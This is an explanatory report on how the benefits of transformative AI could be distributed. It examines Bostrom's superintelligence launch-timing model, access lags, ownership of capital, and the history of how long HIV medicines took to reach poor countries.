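# Who benefits from a rapid transition to transformative AI, and when

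## How people can miss out on the benefits of transformative AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence able to do nearly all economically valuable work, or to change the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The comparison with the industrial revolution comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that explained its use of the term in 2016. Muehlhauser writes in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who heard this definition pictured something too small. To show the scale, he charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, which changed much more after industrialisation than around the Black Death or the two world wars. Economists more often define the term by labour. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) defines it as AI that lets unaided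 machines do every economically valuable task better than humans, which has not happened yet.

A rapid transition is a change to an economy run largely by transformative AI within years or a couple of decades, faster than laws and institutions usually adapt. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek (2024) describes scenarios he built with Donghyun Suh in which the technology arrives after 5 or 20 years, output grows more than tenfold and wages collapse. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lays out the unresolved dispute over whether a real transition would happen that fast. AI that can help install itself in firms and offices may spread faster than earlier general-purpose technologies did. But regulatory approval, liability, reorganisation and political backlash could slow adoption however capable the systems become.

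Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated that each one-point gain on a common index of AI capability had been raising the productivity of AI research by perhaps 9%, and probably less. Progress would keep accelerating without extra people or chips if that figure reached about 15%, and they think it is rising. A transition could still be rapid in the sense used here without reaching 15%.

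People can gain four things from transformative AI, each by a different route. The first is income, from wages, dividends or state payments. The second is the use of AI services, such as a system that can write software or teach a child algebra. The third is medicine, including the therapies against ageing that Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects from superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The fourth is a real say in what AI systems do and who sets the rules for them. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025), in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, rightly list income distribution and decision-making power as separate challenges, since a citizen could live comfortably on payments from a government that no longer needs her taxes, labour or consent. Conversely, someone with no shares and no pay rise can still get a lot out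 of a chatbot. Cunningham and colleagues cite choice experiments suggesting that users get substantially more value from chatbots than the firms earn from them.

### Four ways to miss out

The most obvious way to miss out is to die before the benefits arrive. Someone with advanced Alzheimer's disease today gains nothing from a treatment invented in 2040 that regrows lost neurons. By Bostrom's figure, about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. Patients also have to wait after a treatment is invented. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, summarise work by the economist Ben Jones showing that even with unlimited machine intelligence, progress would have to wait for physical experiments, regulators and human adoption. The access lag is the time between a benefit first existing and a given person being able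 to use it, so a person's total wait is the time until the invention plus this lag.

People can also live to see the benefits of transformative AI but be unable to afford them. Over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. An AI subscription at $20 a month would take more than a fifth of that income, which is less than $1,100 a year, before the cost of a phone or an internet connection. They could not afford a course of medical treatment at rich-country prices.

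People cannot use a technology if an access rule excludes them, even if they can afford it. An access rule, set by a company, state or treaty, determines who may use a technology, when and on what terms. For example, a university laboratory in a country under export controls may have the budget for advanced chips but find no supplier permitted to sell them. Companies also already run some models without releasing them to the public, as 80,000 Hours points out. The restrictions on the strongest models in 2026 are another example.

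The fourth way is to own no share of what produces the income. A worker with a decent wage may not notice the lack of shares until the wage goes. In the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026), the poorer half of American households by wealth held 1.1% of those assets in the first quarter of 2026. If an AI boom added $1 trillion to the value of household shareholdings, the poorer half would get about $11 billion, or less than $200 per household. AI has already driven a stock rally, and at the end of 2025 a record 33% of US household wealth was in stocks, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). How much this matters in the long run depends on the capital share, the part of total income that goes to owners of assets and not to workers. If it stays near today's level, most people can keep living on wages, but many economists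 expect transformative AI to raise it a great deal.

Redistribution and predistribution would help people who cannot pay for the benefits of transformative AI, but not people blocked by export controls or people who die before the benefits arrive. Redistribution moves income or wealth to others after someone has earned it, through taxes, transfers or donations. The best-known proposal is a universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the state to everyone. Predistribution spreads ownership, skills or access beforehand, so that less has to be redistributed later. One example is giving every citizen a block of shares, usually called universal basic capital. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank such schemes by how much control over capital they leave with ordinary people. A basic income lasts only as long as governments keep paying it, whereas shareholders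 receive dividends directly from the company, wherever it moves.

### Why speed and fairness can pull apart

A fast transition leaves institutions little time to spread the gains, and a slow one means that more people die waiting. The first half of that sentence now has a fairly careful model behind it. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, holds fixed the amount of work that machines eventually take over, at roughly a third of labour tasks, and varies only the speed. Displaced workers enter a retraining system that can handle only so many people a year. If $U$ is the number of people in the system and $Z$ its capacity, the number who finish each year is

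$$M = Z\left(1 - e^{-\rho U/Z}\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the rate at which people would finish if there were no queue. With few people waiting, nearly everyone moves through at the normal rate. With many, completions level off at $Z$ and each person's wait gets longer. Some give up and leave the labour force for disability insurance or retirement. Those who do get through arrive in their new occupations in a bunch, which pushes wages down there and makes the wait less worthwhile for the people still in it.

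Levy Yeyati then compares a slow path, where adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level, with a fast path, where it takes 4.4 years. He sets retraining capacity at 2.625% of the workforce a year, which is the peak flow of displaced workers on the slow path. The peak on the fast path is more than three times as high, close to 9%. The share of displaced workers who permanently leave the labour force is 8% on the slow path and 26% on the fast path.

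Faster adoption also brings the productivity gains sooner. By his welfare measure, these gains make up for the loss if full adoption raises labour productivity by at least 7.2%. If only market output counts, the threshold is 12%. Transformative AI would, almost by definition, raise productivity by many times either figure. So the model shows that a rapid transition can make society richer overall even while a quarter of displaced workers drop out, and his welfare measure gives those workers no extra weight. Employers have little reason to slow down for their sake. One more displacement at the peak of the slower transition costs the other people in the queue the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings, and the employer pays none of it. If anything, the model understates the harm from transformative AI, because it assumes there are jobs after retraining, and AI that does nearly all valuable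 work would leave few.

Cunningham and colleagues worry that regulators and democratic procedures, as well as retraining, could fall behind, and that political elites might use a temporary surge in power to capture these institutions. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), deeper automation made wealth concentrate further and faster, leaving less time for cheap intervention. The link between wealth concentration and the capital share is an assumption of that simulation, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence.

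These concerns have to be weighed against the deaths that occur during a delay, which come to some 62 million a year at 170,000 a day. AI-derived medicine would not have prevented all of them, and how many it would have prevented depends heavily on the access lag, the time between a drug's invention and its reaching patients. A patient in a poor country benefits equally whether the drug is invented five years earlier or the lag is cut by five years. If haste brings the invention forward by five years but adds ten to the lag, because the institutions that would have paid for the drug are in disarray, she gets it five years later than she otherwise would have.

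### When they do not

Delaying AI does not always make its benefits fairer. Bostrom lists ways a pause on AI development could go wrong, several of which concentrate power. A pause with an exemption for national security would move the work from civilian to military hands, with less democratic oversight. Enforcing a pause might take a strong system of control, which could remain after it had served its purpose. A ban on training new models also protects whoever already has the best one.

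Rapid progress can lower prices. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, note that users in more than 150 countries have downloaded open-source models hundreds of millions of times, and that the price developers pay to use an advanced model over the internet is falling rapidly. They take seriously the possibility that markets will spread much of the benefit without intervention. This seems plausible for ordinary AI services so long as several companies compete to sell them. It is much less plausible if one developer pulls far ahead, and cheap access to last year's model helps little if the gains go to whoever has this year's. Clare and colleagues also point out that distributing the resources needed for frontier development could slow that development and delay the scientific advances people hope it will bring.

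Unfairness can also cause delay. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a count cited by Cunningham and colleagues. People object to data centres for many reasons, but a town that expects no share of the gains has little reason to accept one.

Where the conflict is real, resolving it requires a view about whose interests count. The person-affecting view evaluates an outcome by how it affects people who exist, not by how many people come to exist. Long delays look bad on this view because people alive now will die during them, while the unborn generations who would inherit a safer technology don't count in their own right. On the rival, impersonal view, those generations do count. Bostrom observes that the risk of human extinction then becomes a central concern, and waiting some decades can look worthwhile if it makes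 extinction less likely.

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone who is worse off. This goes further than the point that $100 does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Bostrom gives the example of a rich person who has run out of cash and needs a taxi home, so the $100 would do them as much good as it would a poor person. A prioritarian still gives it to the poor person. Bostrom argues that the view favours an earlier date for superintelligence, because the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose and the least time to wait. But that argument needs the benefits to reach them, and his paper leaves distribution out of scope. The badly off also include the clerk who drops out of the retraining queue. A prioritarian therefore needs to know the access lag as well as the launch date to decide which policy to prefer.

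Eight cases help fill this gap. Bostrom's model shows how long it makes sense for people alive today to wait under various assumptions about risk, though it assumes that a successful launch helps everyone at once. The history of life-saving medicines shows how many years people in poor countries have waited for access. The restrictions on the strongest AI models in 2026 show who gets access under such rules and who doesn't, and an economic argument about ownership traces where income would go if machines did all the work and nobody intervened. The remaining four are families of proposals: taxes for an economy with little paid work, promises by AI companies to give away very large profits, public ownership of those companies, and the sharing of AI benefits between countries. Nobody has tried any of these on the scale that transformative AI would call for. For each, one can establish who pays,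 who receives, when the benefit arrives and who could take it away.

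## A model of how long living people can afford to wait

Bostrom, a philosopher long known for warning about human extinction, wrote *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to work out when superintelligence should arrive, considering only the interests of people already alive. The paper is partly a response to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book argues that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that everyone will also die within a few decades if nobody builds it. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. She could die during the operation, but the disease will eventually kill her without it, and she may have a heart attack while she waits for a better surgeon.

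### Launch now or never

In the simplest version of the model there are only two options, to launch superintelligence today or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, Bostrom supposes that new medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, around 0.07%. People would still die, mostly from accidents and other external causes, but at that rate they would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability $x$ of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy whenever

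$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

which holds for any risk below about 97%. The general form of the test is

$$x < 1 - \frac{q_0\, m_1}{q_1\, m_0}$$

where $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the yearly risks of dying before and after the launch (1/40 and 1/1400), and $q_0$ and $q_1$ stand for how good a year of life is before and after.

Nearly all of this comes from the 1,400-year figure, which assumes medicine that nobody has invented. If superintelligence raised the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good. Bostrom thinks 1,400 years is conservative, because AI might prevent many accidents and infections too. In the discussion under his forum post, he said he had picked the number somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate the point.

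### Waiting for a safer launch

In practice there are many dates between today and never. Researchers could make AI safer if they had more time, but people would go on dying while they worked. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at $p_0$ and falls at a steady rate $k$, so that after $t$ years it is $p_0e^{-kt}$. Someone alive today can then expect to live for

$$E(t) = \frac{1-e^{-m_0 t}}{m_0} + e^{-m_0 t}\left(1 - p_0 e^{-kt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}$$

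more years. The first term is the time she can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance that she is still alive at the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years. Setting the derivative to zero gives a simple rule: launch when the risk has fallen to

$$p^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + k}$$

and launch at once if it is already lower than that.

For example, take a starting risk of 50% that falls by a tenth of itself every year, so that it is 45% after one year and 40.5% after two. This corresponds to $k = 0.105$, and the rule gives a launch risk of about 19%. It takes 9.4 years to get there from 50%, the same wait that Bostrom prints in his table. (One entry in that table is wrong, as a reader who recoded the model noticed. For a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, the wait should be 31.4 years, not 14.3.)

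The rule is a comparison between the risk of dying in a catastrophe and the risk of dying of something else while waiting. Waiting the first year lowers the risk of catastrophe by about five percentage points and carries a 2.5% chance of dying of something else, so it is clearly worth it. Once the risk of catastrophe is down to 19%, another year lowers it by only about two points. The loss from waiting that year is also about two points, because there is a 2.5% chance of dying before a launch that would have gone well 81% of the time.

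During those 9.4 years, 21% of the people now alive would die. Even so, each person alive today would have a 64% chance of getting the long life, compared with 50% if the launch happened today, and expected remaining years would rise from 700 to about 910. The formula also implies, though the paper doesn't draw this out, that waiting too long reduces this figure fairly little. A 20-year wait still gives about 810 expected years. The break-even point comes only after about 28 years, when half of the people now alive would be dead but the risk would be below 3%. So even someone who accepts every assumption and cares only about people now alive should prefer a 20-year delay to a launch today at 50% risk.

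Waits are short when safety research goes very well, because the risk soon becomes small. If the risk falls by 90% a year, waiting 1.7 years is enough. Waits are also short when safety research goes very badly, because waiting achieves so little. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best policy in this version is to launch immediately. This follows if success is worth 35 times as much as the lives people have now, though it seems strange that slow safety research should be a reason to accept a 50% chance of everyone dying.

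### Real death rates

The model gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, whatever their age. Economists call this assumption "perpetual youth", after a model by Olivier Blanchard that *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) describes as elegant "even if not fully realistic". The actual risk of dying is tiny in youth and climbs steeply with age. Bostrom's figure for healthy people aged 20 to 25 in developed countries is 0.05% to 0.08% a year. In American life tables, the risk doesn't reach 2.5% until about the early seventies.

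A constant risk of death can give the right average lifespan and still greatly overstate how many people die early. The 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites come to about 0.75% of the world's population a year, less than a third of the model's rate. At 0.75% a year, about 7% of people would die in 9.4 years, compared with 21% in the model. The model also implies that half of those now alive would be dead in 28 years, but it would probably take more than 40, since the median person is a little over 30.

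The launch rule still works when death rates vary over time, as long as $m_0$ is the death rate at the moment of launch. A death rate of 0.75% gives a launch risk of about 6% and a wait of 20 years. That is somewhat too long, because the people alive today will be older by then and dying faster. If their death rate had risen to 1.1%, the wait would be about 16 years. So Bostrom's round number makes the best wait in this example little more than half as long as it should be. His broader conclusion still holds, because even 20 years is far shorter than the permanent ban that some of his opponents want.

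### Impatience, better lives and diminishing returns

So far the model has given all future years of life equal weight. Many people value distant years less, and Bostrom next discounts future years at 3%, which means that each year counts for about 3% less than the one before. Forty more years become worth about 18, while 1,400 years, or even a billion, become worth about 33. The longer life is now less than twice as good as the present one, and the best wait rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years.

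He then supposes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life today, which shortens the wait to 6.7 years. Some wait would remain even if life became a thousand times as good. When the benefit is that large, the best time to launch depends almost entirely on the chance of getting it, and with a 50% risk of catastrophe, waiting still improves that chance.

Finally, he lets extra years count for less the more of them a person has. He values $x$ discounted years at $x^{1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)$, and takes $\gamma = 0.26$ from studies in health economics. At that value, doubling the rest of your life makes it about 1.67 times as valuable, so you would want at least a 60% chance of success before taking a gamble that either doubles it or kills you now. This change brings the wait back up to 8.4 years.

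| Version of the model | Highest risk worth taking, now or never | Best wait from a 50% risk | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| With 3% discounting | 44% | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Later life also twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Extra years also worth less and less | 61% | 8.4 years | 21% |

The waits are Bostrom's figures for safety progress of 10% a year. He does not state the limits of 44%, 72% and 61%, but they follow from his formulas. These limits deserve more attention than the 97%, which holds only for someone who values a year of life a thousand years from now as much as a year of life now.

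The waits in the table are much less stable when safety research is slow. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and research reduces it by 1% a year, the best wait is zero in the first version, 29 years with discounting, zero again once later life is twice as good, and 4.4 years with diminishing returns. Nobody knows what the risk is now or how fast research is reducing it, so it would be a mistake to take a launch date from any of these tables. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers.

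### A pause after AGI exists

All these versions assume that someone could launch superintelligence today. Bostrom drops this assumption by dividing the wait into the time until artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists and a deliberate pause between that point and full deployment. AGI is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of the pause, when researchers can first test the real system and use it to help them. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the five years after that, and then 2% a year indefinitely.

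Suppose AGI is five years away, the risk today would be 50%, and safety work reduces it by 10% a year until AGI arrives. The best pause is then 1.3 years, and the risk at launch is about 15%. Pauses of 0.3 and 1.3 years recur throughout his results, and those are exactly the points at which he assumed that fast safety progress ends. So the finding that a pause should last about a year mostly restates his assumption about how long the burst of progress will last. The more useful lesson is that, if he is right about the burst, a year of delay improves safety more after AGI exists than before.

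Under the model, decision-makers who could also speed up progress before AGI often should. In the same scenario with a starting risk of 20%, the best launch date is 3.7 years earlier than it would otherwise be. With a starting risk of 80%, it is three years after AGI arrives. Bostrom's slogan for this policy is "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Progress in ordinary medicine could lengthen the pause. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years without AGI, waiting 50 years for safety research would expose them to no more risk of death than waiting less than 10 years does now. Several readers complained that he treats this possibility as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile.

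The other is testing. In a further version of the model, nobody knows the true risk when AGI arrives, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to the risk at that moment. The best plan is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. In the five-year scenario, testing delays the average launch from 1.5 to 3.0 years after AGI and cuts the average risk from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another scenario, it brings the launch forward by two years. He points out that this only works if the people in charge are willing to act on a failed test.

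All of this assumes that someone can choose the launch date. Real pauses could go wrong in many ways besides concentrating power. A pause could come too early, so that people think it was pointless and refuse the next one. Regulators could demand paperwork that slows useful applications without reducing the real danger. Some countries could cheat. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause on training, which would make progress explosive once the pause ended. A brief moratorium could also quietly become permanent.

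One reader objected online that several of these describe a failed pause rather than a pause itself. A successful one would also cover chips and algorithms, and would last until there was agreement on safety. That is true, but anyone campaigning for a pause has to consider the chance that it fails. Bostrom gives no probabilities for his failures, so he can't show from his list that attempting a pause would do more harm than good. He most favours a leading company using some of its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He also sees some promise in a short, verified halt agreed between close rivals, which partly resembles the pacing proposals of 2026.

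### Who gains from haste

The best launch date for a person depends on their own risk of dying. Under the launch rule, and with a risk that starts at 50% and falls by a tenth a year, a patient with a 10% chance of dying each year should want to wait about four months. Someone whose yearly risk of dying will still be only 0.5% two decades from now should want to wait 24 years. Both figures follow from the paper's formula but do not appear in the paper. Bostrom notes that such differences could lead to endless delay, because if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group of them will have its own reasons to wait.

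Poverty also shortens the wait. In the version with discounting, raising the quality of later life from twice to ten times that of the present cuts the wait from 6.7 years to 4.1. The higher ratio better fits someone who is hungry or in constant pain, because her life has more room for improvement. Bostrom observes that people in poor countries also have fewer years left on average, despite being younger, so their age is not a reason for them to wait longer. Life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries, though the gap in average remaining years among people now living there is much smaller.

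A prioritarian should want an earlier launch than the main model implies. How much earlier depends on who counts as worse off when people differ in age, and Bostrom considers four ways to decide this. One treats people with few years left as worse off, which gives extra weight to the old and favours haste. Another treats people who have lived few years so far as worse off, which gives extra weight to the young and favours delay. He rejects this second view with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a disease that will kill them at 30, and there is only one dose of a drug that would let either of them live to 50. It seems wrong that the 10-year-old should have a stronger claim just because he has lived fewer years so far.

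Counting total lifespan avoids this problem, because both children would die at the same age without the drug. In rich countries it again favours haste, because people around 80 can expect the shortest total lives. Today's children will benefit from decades of medical progress, and today's centenarians have already outlived almost everyone. In poor countries, high infant mortality makes the answer less clear, and he leaves it open.

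The fourth way is what he calls the "full cup". On this view it is bad to die before about 70, but living much longer adds little. This favours much longer waits. Suppose a 20-year-old has an 80% chance of reaching 70 as things are. If reaching 70 were all that mattered, even a perfect outcome could only raise this chance to 100%, so she should refuse any launch with a risk above 20%.

Bostrom replies that people undervalue late years because old age now brings illness, loneliness and pain, which superintelligence is supposed to remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is a good answer to the claim that late years are worth little. It is a weaker answer to the related "fair innings" view, which he mentions in a footnote, because even if an 80-year-old's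 extra years were very valuable to her, it could still be unfair to gain them by risking a child's chance of growing up.

### Future people and consent

Haggstrom, a mathematician who names Bostrom among his greatest influences, objects in *Full speed ahead!* that the paper counts only people alive today, and mostly their well-being rather than what they want. He thinks ordinary people would find it absurd to risk dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance of living to 1,000, and he expects most of them to reject even a 1% risk. He has no survey to back this up, but it seems plausible. Many people want their children to outlive them and humanity to continue, and a formula for one person's remaining years includes neither wish.

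Bostrom does consider people's love for their families. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they may want an earlier one for her sake, and he thinks these preferences roughly cancel out. He also told critics online that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated morality, and that it helps to work out the implications of each part separately. Haggstrom had expected this defence and calls it a deniability clause. He has a point about the tone, since Bostrom states in the paper, without qualification, that surgery is the appropriate analogy. The calculation is still useful to readers who keep in mind what it leaves out.

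His other complaint is about consent. He would require at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence, and Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. Bostrom answered a similar criticism by saying that one can analyse a choice without deciding who should make it, as a doctor might for a patient. That answer is reasonable but limited. People who die during a delay didn't consent to the delay either, but nobody is imposing old age on them, while a handful of companies would be imposing the risk of a launch on everyone else.

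The weight given to future generations matters much more than any of the adjustments for discounting or quality of life. Bostrom argued in 2003 that if all potential future lives count, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He also argued then that someone who cares only about existing people has to balance safety against speed, so the 2026 paper, which can look like a reversal, develops a position he already held.

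Even for someone who cares only about humanity's survival, the timing model would give a delay far shorter than millions of years, because something else could wipe humanity out in the meantime. If the chance of that is 0.1% a year (an illustrative guess), that person should wait until the launch risk falls to just under 1%. If the risk starts at 50% and safety research cuts it by 10% a year, that takes about 38 years. The disagreement in this example is therefore between waiting roughly 9 years (or 16 to 20 with realistic death rates) and waiting about 38. The gap would be far wider if safety research stalled.

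Even a little concern for later generations can justify a much longer wait. The reader who found the error in Bostrom's table also calculated the effect of giving up 10% of living people's expected years for the sake of later generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the launch moves from 8 months away to 11 years away, and people alive today still expect about 1,000 years each. In the example with a 50% risk, the same sacrifice roughly doubles the wait, to just under 20 years, and cuts the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%. The sacrifice seems worthwhile for anyone who cares about their descendants at all.

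The same reader compared the 97% limit to a policy that would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years. This policy gives the same expected years of life as a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone, and it is better for the future because the survivors could have children. Almost everybody would call the policy monstrous, so the reader asked how the launch could be acceptable.

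Bostrom replied that he meant the test only to show when life expectancy goes up, not which risks are acceptable. He added that killing people at random may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, and that the lottery produces extremely unequal outcomes, which some people mind even when everyone had the same chance beforehand. These replies weaken the comparison, but they also imply that expected years of life can't settle whether a risk is acceptable, and this applies just as much to launching at a risk of 19%.

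### Who gets the longer life

Bostrom's only comment on how the benefits would be distributed is that citizens of the leading country, or people involved in the launch, might gain more than others. In his formula, everybody's risk of dying falls to 0.07% on the day of a successful launch. Yet he doubts that systems just short of AGI would reduce death rates quickly, because treatments have to go through clinical trials and then take more time to spread around the world. Superintelligence might well shorten the trials, but it wouldn't by itself get anyone to pay for treating people in poor countries such as Malawi.

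The following are this report's own calculations, using Bostrom's formulas without discounting, for a person who either gets the new medicine late or may never get it. Until she gets it, she has the usual 2.5% chance of dying each year. For the waits, the starting risk is again 50% and progress is 10% a year.

| Access after a successful launch | Expected years after success | Highest risk worth taking, now or never | Best wait |
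|---|---|---|---|
| Certain and immediate | 1,400 | 97% | 9.4 years |
| Certain, after 20 years | 865 | 95% | 9.5 years |
| 10% chance of ever getting it | 176 | 77% | 11.5 years |
| 1% chance of ever getting it | 54 | 25% | 22 years |

An access lag of 20 years barely changes the limit or the best launch date, but the person loses more than 500 expected years and has a 39% chance of dying before she gets access. The limit barely changes because it only compares a launch with no launch, and 865 years is still far better than 40. A government could therefore use Bostrom's test to show that a launch was in the interest of people in poor countries, and the result would be almost the same whether they waited two days or two decades for the medicine. Past medicines have often taken many years to reach such countries.

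The results differ for people who may never get the medicine. Someone with a 1% chance of ever getting it should refuse a launch at any risk above about 25%, and should want to wait more than twice as long as someone who is sure of getting it. Someone with no chance gains no years from a launch and should refuse any risk to her life, unless she expects to benefit in some other way. A commenter on Bostrom's post asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got the longer life. Average life expectancy would then rise by about four and a half hours, and the highest acceptable risk would be roughly 1 in 80,000.

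This weakens the prioritarian case for haste, because the poor are the most likely to have to wait for the medicine or go without it. The best wait for a poor person with a 10% chance of access is two years longer than for an otherwise identical rich person who is certain of access. The poor person would gain more from better access than from an earlier launch.

A year of delay before the launch exposes her to the same risk of dying of ordinary causes as a year of lag after it, but only the delay gives researchers time to make the launch safer. If the launch happens today, with a 50% risk of catastrophe and a 20-year lag, she can expect about 430 more years. A 10-year delay cuts the risk of catastrophe to 17% and raises her expectation to about 565 years, even if the lag stays the same. If governments also use those 10 years to build clinics and agree on who pays, and so cut the lag to 10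 years, she can expect about 715. Her total wait is then 20 years, the same as with a launch today.

Some people could also end up worse off than if there had been no launch. One critic of the post pointed out that AI might obey a powerful few and leave everyone else in servitude with no way out. In the formula, death is the worst possible outcome. If a launch could lead to something worse than death, all the limits in the table are too high. Another commenter answered that nobody would have an economic reason to enslave people once machines did everything better. That removes one motive, but people have also dominated others for reasons that had little to do with their labour.

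What people gain matters as well as whether they gain it. Chad Jones's 2024 paper *The A.I. Dilemma* studies a related problem, in which AI speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. A planner who weighs everyone's welfare decides how long to run it. In Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports the same pattern, measuring this loss of value with a number $\theta$. When $\theta$ is above 1, there is a ceiling on how much good consumption can do, and the planner tolerates very little risk of extinction no matter how fast AI makes the economy grow. The planner tolerates much more risk when $\theta$ is 1 or lower.

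Jones also found that the tolerable risk rises greatly if AI reduces death rates as well as raising incomes. People can only enjoy wealth while they are alive, and most people in rich countries would not accept a large risk of death to become ten times richer. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends mainly on medical advances. Someone who expects a dividend from AI but no new treatments should tolerate far less risk than Bostrom's heart patient.

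## How long past life-saving medicines took to reach the poor

HIV drugs took about 19 years to reach half of the people living with the virus. After a year of use, COVID-19 vaccines had reached under 4% of people in the poorest countries. A cheap version of lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV, arrived in Zambia 17 months after American regulators approved the original. In Bostrom's model, a 20-year lag shortens a person's expected life by centuries.

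### HIV treatment

Doctors in rich countries began treating HIV with combinations of antiretroviral drugs in 1996. The virus soon becomes resistant to a single drug, but three together can suppress it for decades. Bradol and Szumilin write in *AIDS* that these combinations had brought deaths under control in high-income countries by the late 1990s. But 95% of infected people lived in developing countries, according to Scoop, a New Zealand news site. A year of treatment cost $10,000 to $15,000 in the United States, more than any developing country's yearly output per person.

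In February 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a three-drug AIDS treatment to the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) for $350 per patient per year and to governments for $600. The same drugs cost about $10,400 in the United States, according to MSF's *AIDS Triple Therapy for Less than $1 a Day* (2001). Cipla could make them because Indian law at the time allowed patents on ways of making a medicine but not on the medicine itself.

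The companies that owned the patents preferred tiered pricing, in which a seller charges poorer countries less. Under a UN-backed scheme, Senegal paid them $1,008 to $1,821 per patient, or 1.7 to 3 times what Cipla was asking from governments. The companies refused to disclose their prices for Uganda and Rwanda. Under tiered pricing the seller controls the prices, so a poor country has little bargaining power unless someone else can make the product. Once Cipla could make the drugs, the patent owners cut their prices considerably, as MSF (2001) showed in a chart of the months around Cipla's offer.

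*A Dollar A Day*, a history of the market for HIV drugs, divides the fall in price into three stages. Activists first persuaded companies to offer charitable prices to pilot projects, which cut the price from over $15,000 to about $1,000 between 2000 and 2001. Deliberately creating a generic market cut it to $350 by 2003, and further work on that market cut it to $140 by 2005. Cipla's offer of $350 therefore took about two years to become the going price.

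Patents still blocked generic drugs in many countries. In November 2001, World Trade Organization (WTO) members meeting in Doha adopted the *Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health*, which affirms that WTO patent rules should not stop governments from protecting public health. Their main tool for doing so is the compulsory licence, by which a state lets another manufacturer use a patent without the owner's consent, in return for payment. Public Eye warns in *TRIPS flexibilities* that governments have found compulsory licences much harder to use in practice than in theory.

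Poor countries also needed money. The Global Fund, founded in 2002, collects contributions from many donors and buys medicines for many countries, an arrangement called pooled purchasing. The United States started PEPFAR, its own HIV programme, in 2003. The table gives world figures. The first five rows come from *Leaving no one behind* and the last from IDPC's *2025 Global AIDS Update* (2025).

| Year | People with HIV | On treatment | Share treated |
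|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 27.4 million | 0.6 million | 2.2% |
| 2005 | 30.1 million | 2.0 million | 6.6% |
| 2010 | 32.4 million | 8.0 million | 24.7% |
| 2013 | 34.3 million | 13.4 million | 39.1% |
| 2018 | 37.9 million | 23.3 million | 62% |
| 2024 | 40.8 million | about 31 million | 77% |

By 2005 the price of HIV drugs had fallen by about 99%, yet only one in fifteen people with HIV was on treatment. Most of the growth in treatment came later, as donors and governments paid for drugs, laboratories and nurses. If coverage rose steadily between 2013 and 2018, it passed 50% in 2015. Lack of access explains only part of this delay, because until 2015 the World Health Organization (WHO) advised doctors to wait before treating people whose immune systems were still fairly strong. In sub-Saharan Africa, where about two-thirds of people with HIV live, life expectancy rose from 56.5 years in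 2010 to 62.3 in 2024, partly because of treatment.

The harm from delay is clearest in South Africa, which records about 94% of adult deaths. Its public antiretroviral programme began only in 2004, and President Thabo Mbeki's government hindered the early roll-out. Johnson, May and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the impact of antiretroviral treatment on adult mortality trends*, built a model of the epidemic and fitted it to infection surveys and death records. They then ran the model with no treatment, and again with a prompt roll-out in which South Africa adopted each WHO guideline when it was published and patients started treatment about six months after qualifying.

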